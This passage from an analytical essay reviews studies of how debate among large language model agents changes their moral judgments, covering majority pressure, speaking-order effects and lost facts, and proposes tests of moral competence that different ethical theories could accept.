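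Suppose a model is asked each moral question in two equivalent wordings, and its answers conflict 20% of the time. One answer in each conflicting pair is wrong, so the model's accuracy across all its answers is at most 90%. The test gives no lower limit on accuracy, because a model that is always wrong can be perfectly consistent.

Some consistency checks can detect a model that reverses every correct answer. If exactly one of three patients should receive a donated organ, such a model will answer "yes" for two of them. But a model that always picks the youngest patient will pass, and so will one that always picks the sickest. Realists can treat a contradiction as proof of a false belief, and expressivists can treat it as a conflict between attitudes, but neither can use consistency to choose between two coherent sets of values.

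The remaining option is to wait and see whether people come to endorse a model's judgments. This fits the view that correct values are what people would value on reflection, as long as they have learned and reflected in the meantime. Habermas would want everyone affected to be able to accept the judgment in a free discussion. A realist who uses this test has to assume that moral opinion tends to move towards the truth, as Huemer believes.

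Models could influence the result by persuading people. To prevent this, researchers could record a model's verdicts, keep them secret, and compare them years later with the opinions of people who had thought about the questions without the model's help. That would not remove the influence of other AI models on those people or on the wider culture.

For a faster test, researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1750 and ask it about slavery. If the model condemned slavery when most of its training text accepted it, this would be some evidence that the model could improve on the opinions it had learned from. A model that disagreed with its sources at random would also sometimes match later opinion, so the researchers would need to ask many questions and choose them without looking at the model's answers. Only someone who already accepted that later opinion was an improvement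 could count this as a test of moral competence.

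## What deliberation does to AI groups' moral judgments

Discussion might raise a group's moral competence, even if nobody can measure that competence directly. One agent may notice that a policy would break a promise, and another that it would harm people who had no say in it. After they talk, each can consider both points. But agents may also change their minds because they are outnumbered or because another agent wrote more, neither of which has anything to do with who is right.

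Suppose an agent has competence *p* before a discussion. Let *b* be the probability that the discussion corrects a wrong judgment, and *h* the probability that it overturns a right one. The agent's competence afterwards is

$$p'=p(1-h)+(1-p)\,b.$$

Discussion raises competence only if $b/h$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. An agent that is right 60% of the time gains only if discussion corrects its wrong judgments more than 1.5 times as readily as it overturns its right ones. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, the ratio must exceed 4. Persuasion that is equally likely to change a right judgment and a wrong one therefore makes a fairly good judge worse. If *b* and *h* are both 0.3, for example, the first agent's competence falls from 60% to 54%.

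### Five models and a car without brakes

In the Moral Machine survey, people in 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, an undated paper that cites work from as late as September 2025, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 such dilemmas to five models: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek chat model. Each model first voted alone and gave its reasons. If the votes differed, the models read one another's reasons and debated for up to five rounds, speaking in random order. The models were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas in the first vote and on 94.7% by the end.

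The researchers gave each trait of the potential victims a score. A score of 0.58 for species, for example, means the car was 58 percentage points more likely to spare humans than animals. A score of 1 means the trait always decided who was spared, and 0 means it made no difference. Across nine traits, the average distance between the models' scores and people's was 0.209 for the first votes and 0.315 for the group's decisions. Todorov and colleagues conclude that debate turned varied judgments into simple rules, such as always saving humans.

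Models that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing their vote. Qwen began closest to people, at a distance of 0.111, but changed its vote in 34% of the dilemmas and ended at 0.320. Votes also changed more often when messages were longer, although difficult dilemmas may have caused both. The models moved closer to people on age and gender, where they had often disagreed with each other at first, so the researchers suggest that real disagreement keeps a group balanced. Fitness was an exception, since it produced the most vote changes and the models moved further from people.

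Taking a majority vote would cause some of the hardening even without any persuasion. Suppose four of the five models always spare the humans and the fifth always spares the animals. Their separate votes favour the humans 80% of the time, which gives a score of 0.6. A majority vote favours the humans every time and scores 1. The paper's main comparison doesn't include a majority vote without debate, so it does not show how much the discussion contributed. Before the debate, the five models' individual distances from people averaged 0.277. Pooling their votes reduced the distance to 0.209 because some of their differences cancelled out. For someone choosing between one model and a debating group, the distance therefore rises from 0.277 to 0.315.

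The largest distance is on legality, where the models apparently favoured people who were breaking traffic rules and humans favoured those who were not. This is strange enough to suggest that the analysis reversed a sign. Correcting the sign would lower both totals but leave the rise between them unchanged.

### Groups made of one model

Copies of a single model can also change their moral judgments when they talk to each other. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Each model rated how acceptable it was to harm one person to benefit others, on a scale from 1 to 7, both alone and in groups of two or three copies. The groups talked for six rounds, and then each copy gave a final rating privately.

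In one dilemma, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and considers poisoning the patient. Groups rated this kind of direct, personal harm as more acceptable than lone models did. Across all models, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3, and in GPT-4.1 it appeared only in the larger groups. When the harm was indirect, as when the doctor presses a hospital override instead, the ratings did not change significantly.

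Todorov's voting arithmetic cannot explain this result, because each agent gave its own rating. The copies also had no differences in training to share. The tendency appeared only when the agents interacted, like the collective bias in the naming game. But the six rounds also gave each agent more time to reflect than a lone model had, so some of the shift may come from extra reasoning rather than from hearing another agent.

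Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many. According to a study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, this happens because groups give more weight to consequences, not because they care less about moral rules. The researchers think the AI groups differ, with some becoming less sensitive to rules and others more impartial between people. This explanation is less certain than the shift itself, because the paper describes GPT-4.1 groups as more willing to break a rule when the benefit is large, while a later poster by Keshmirian and colleagues describes them as more impartial.

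The poster also reports that the direction of the shift depends on who is in the group. Pairs of different models became less willing to accept the harm, as did pairs in which the researchers told one agent to reason from duties and the other from consequences. Pairs of duty-minded agents became more willing to accept it. A general rule that AI groups are more utilitarian would therefore be wrong, and a developer could determine which way a group shifts by choosing its members.

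### Who speaks first

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2026) used less exotic dilemmas, taken from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. The researchers gave the 1,000 posts that had divided readers most to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models could blame the poster, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information. They debated in pairs or all three together, for at most four rounds.

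When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28% and Gemini in 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was the most compliant of the three. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed within one round almost 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

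The researchers estimated how strongly each model stuck to its own verdict and how strongly it followed others:

| Model | Increase in the odds of repeating its own last verdict | Increase in the odds of a verdict for each agent that had just given it in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 times | 9.2 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 times | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

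In three-way debates, GPT-4.1 steered the verdict on more than 70% of the posts to "not at fault" when it spoke first and Claude spoke last. This effect vanished when Claude spoke second. Speaking order has no bearing on whether a post's author is to blame, so these shifts cannot come from better information about the case.

The models also cited different values. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. The overlap between the values the two models in a debate cited grew by 30–60% when they moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6–17% when they stayed deadlocked. The models may have persuaded each other about what mattered, or they may have changed their verdicts first and then found reasons to match. Checking whether the cited values changed before the verdicts did would help distinguish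 these explanations.

Instructions to debate can alone change a model's judgment. Answering without a debate partner, Gemini cleared the author in about 27% of cases and blamed both sides in 25%. In the first round of a debate, before it had seen any other answer, it cleared the author in 51–52% and blamed both sides in 6–7%. Anyone who compared the final verdicts only with Gemini's solo answers would wrongly attribute this change to the discussion.

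### Good reasons and lost facts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen's agents gave arguments as well as verdicts, so it is hard to tell whether reasons or social pressure moved them. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tried to separate these influences using eight models and 78 moral dilemmas. They showed each model an argument for a position on a seven-point scale. If that position was within two points of the model's own, the model typically moved 30–50% of the way towards it. If it was four or more points away, the model typically moved only 7–24%. Adjusting for the quality of the arguments, as rated by another model, made little difference. On a small set of factual questions, distance had no significant effect in three of the four models tested.

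An agent that gives less weight to views far from its own will learn little from a critic who thinks its whole outlook is mistaken. The number of opponents also mattered. When an agent discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself assigned positions to argue, the more capable models held out against a majority but gave in when all three opposed them. A single dissenter can therefore protect a group from false unanimity, as long as the dissenter does not give in first.

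Groups can also lose information during discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the facts of each case among several agents and assigned each agent an initial answer of yes or no. Their 710 ethical cases came from the same Reddit forum, and another 1,044 cases came from news stories. After three rounds in which every agent could read all the others' messages, groups of GPT-4.1 agents still mentioned 47% of the critical facts in the ethical cases. Gemini 3 groups mentioned 77%, and Qwen 3.5 groups 78%. On news stories, GPT-4.1 groups lost up to 73% of the critical facts, while the agents' positions moved closer together.

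An agent may leave a fact out of its last message because everyone already knows it, so these figures may overstate how much the groups had stopped considering. But Wan and colleagues also found that the surviving facts could give a misleading picture of the issue and harm moral judgment. Measuring the loss of facts is useful for questions about values because it doesn't require knowing the right verdict. People who disagree about whether the author of a post was at fault can still agree that a group should not forget what the author did.

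### Values in simulated societies

Longer simulations might show whether repeated conversations change agents' values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 agents from answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics and daily life. Each agent had a background, a communication style and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. The agents held 3,895 private one-on-one conversations, about six per agent, on topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. Another model then judged which values each agent had expressed.

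| Model | Agents that expressed their assigned values at the start | Agents whose values changed later | Agents that expressed their assigned values at the start when given no background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 2% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 4% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% | 6% | 39% |

Most of the mismatch between the agents' assigned and final values was there from the start, so comparing only those two would have wrongly suggested that conversation had changed most of the agents. The share of agents with traditional, security-minded values was 10% by assignment but ended at 18% for GPT-4o, 37% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. These increases mainly reflect how the models expressed their assigned values, rather than a society becoming more conservative. Studies of value drift therefore need to measure the values agents express after they receive their instructions but before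 they interact.

Atif and colleagues did not quite do this. Their starting measure covers each agent's first two conversations, so any change during them counts as a failure at the start. Their later measure covers the agent's whole history, so the first two conversations dilute any later change. The low rates of drift are good evidence that these agents did not keep changing from one conversation to the next, but they do not rule out an early shift.

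Assigned values can still have large effects on what a group does. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to work, share information and obtain enough resources to survive. The population quickly collapsed when instructions weakened every agent's concern for others, and the community was stable when they strengthened it. Weakening respect for tradition produced a brief boom. However, a community's survival does not show that its values are right, since a slave society can also be stable.

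### Debates with known answers

Factual questions have known answers, so debates about them can show how discussion affects competence. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu tested open models on multiple-choice science questions and questions about popular misconceptions. Agents answered alone, learned how many of their peers had chosen another option, and answered again. When most of a group began with the right answer, its final consensus was correct 94–100% of the time on the science questions and 71–100% on the misconceptions. When most began with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one at most 36% of the time and often became unanimous in its mistake.

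Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents did not help, and groups that mixed different models did worse than their best member. Hu also looked for a way to block only the harmful changes of mind, those in which an agent abandoned a right answer. This requires knowing which first answers were right, and the models' confidence and internal states indicated that only imperfectly. Avoiding unanimous panels of wrong peers did help, because harmful changes were about 2.2 times as common with those panels as with mixed ones.

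These agents saw votes without arguments, so the study is better evidence of how majorities sway agents than of what reasoned debate can do. But the pattern explains how discussion can improve average accuracy while making errors harder to spot. Suppose 80% of agents start out right on easy questions, which make up 70% of the total, and 30% start out right on the rest. On average, 65% of the first answers are right. If every group moves to its initial majority, 70% of the final answers are right, but the groups are as unanimous on the questions they get wrong as on those they get right. A majority vote without discussion would have been just as accurate and would have left a record of the disagreement.

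Hu had an answer key, so he could tell which groups had reached the right answer and which had become more firmly committed to a wrong one. Todorov and colleagues had only human preferences to compare with, and they decline to say whether their group's decisions were morally worse than its members' first votes.

### Two readings of the same numbers

Their caution is justified, because distance from the average human choice counts as error only if human preferences are the target. Combining the distances they report with each model's scores gives approximate figures for six of the nine traits:

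| What the car favours | People | Models' first votes | Group's decisions | Change in distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.91 | +0.19 |
| People of higher social status | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.18 | +0.16 |
| Fitter people | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | +0.06 |
| Younger people | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| One sex over the other | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

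A moral realist might believe that a car should always put humans before animals and more lives before fewer, and should ignore status, fitness, age and sex. The correct scores would then be 1 for the first two rows and 0 for the other four, which would reverse every verdict in the last column. Debate made the models less inclined to favour people of high status, which is a loss by the human measure, and more inclined to favour one sex, which is a gain by that measure. Across these six traits, the models' average distance from people rises from 0.10 to 0.20 after debate, but their average distance from the realist's scores falls from 0.22 to 0.12. A realist who gives animals' lives more weight would disagree about the first row, and the data can't settle which realist is right.

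The measure is also doubtful for those who take human values as the target. Suppose 80% of people would save the humans in a certain dilemma. A majoritarian thinks saving the humans is then correct every time, but a car that always does so scores 1, while people score 0.6. The measure rewards a group for reproducing the mixture of human opinion, which is useful for simulating a survey but not for deciding what the majority would want.

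For a conventionalist, the average combines the answers of communities with different norms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Moral Machine answers fall into three major clusters of countries, and that models' own judgments vary with the language of the prompt. People's choices also depend on the options they are given. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added alternatives to 307 dilemmas and found that both people and models consistently preferred a compromise when they could choose one. The Moral Machine offers no compromises, and its participants answered alone. If the target is people's reflective values, AI groups should be compared with people who have also discussed the dilemmas, and those people might move away from the average too.

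Someone who denies that there is an independent answer would read the figures as a record of changing attitudes. An expressivist who dislikes favouring the rich can welcome the fall in the status score without claiming that the group discovered anything. Habermas would look at how the group reached agreement. The pull of the majority and the effects of speaking order suggest that the better argument often didn't decide the outcome, and none of the people such a car might hit took part in the discussion.

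### A test that several views could accept

A better experiment would test whether discussion makes verdicts depend more on relevant facts and less on irrelevant details. Researchers could write cases about hospital policy, such as whether relatives may stay overnight, and split the facts of each case among the agents. One fact would be important, such as whether overnight visits help patients recover, and patients and staff would say beforehand which way it should count.

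Each case would then have two variants. In one, the researchers would reverse the important fact. In the other, they would change only an irrelevant detail, such as the names or the order in which the agents speak. A group that shares reasons should often change its verdict in the first variant, in the direction that patients and staff specified, and rarely in the second. The results might look like this:

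| Group | Verdict changes with the important fact | Verdict changes with an irrelevant detail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without discussion | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Discussion that shares reasons | 75% | 10% | 65 points |
| Discussion that spreads persuasion | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

Other groups would exchange verdicts without reasons, to measure the effect of knowing only how many members hold each view. The researchers should also test a single agent that has all the facts and revises its answer as many times as the groups do. If it does as well as a discussing group, the benefit comes from having the facts and time to think, and the conversation is unnecessary.

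Realists could accept a larger difference as progress because a judge who ignores relevant facts can be right only by luck. Expressivists could accept it if they want decisions to rest on facts, as most people do. For those who look to human values, the researchers would also hold a secret ballot of patients and staff who had heard the same facts, discussed them without AI and been offered compromises. To apply Habermas's standard, they would ask everyone affected whether they could accept the group's policy, and count the objections the agents had missed.

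These measures could still give different results. A group might use the facts better than before but settle on a policy that most patients reject after careful thought. A majoritarian would call that a failure, while a realist might think the patients were wrong.
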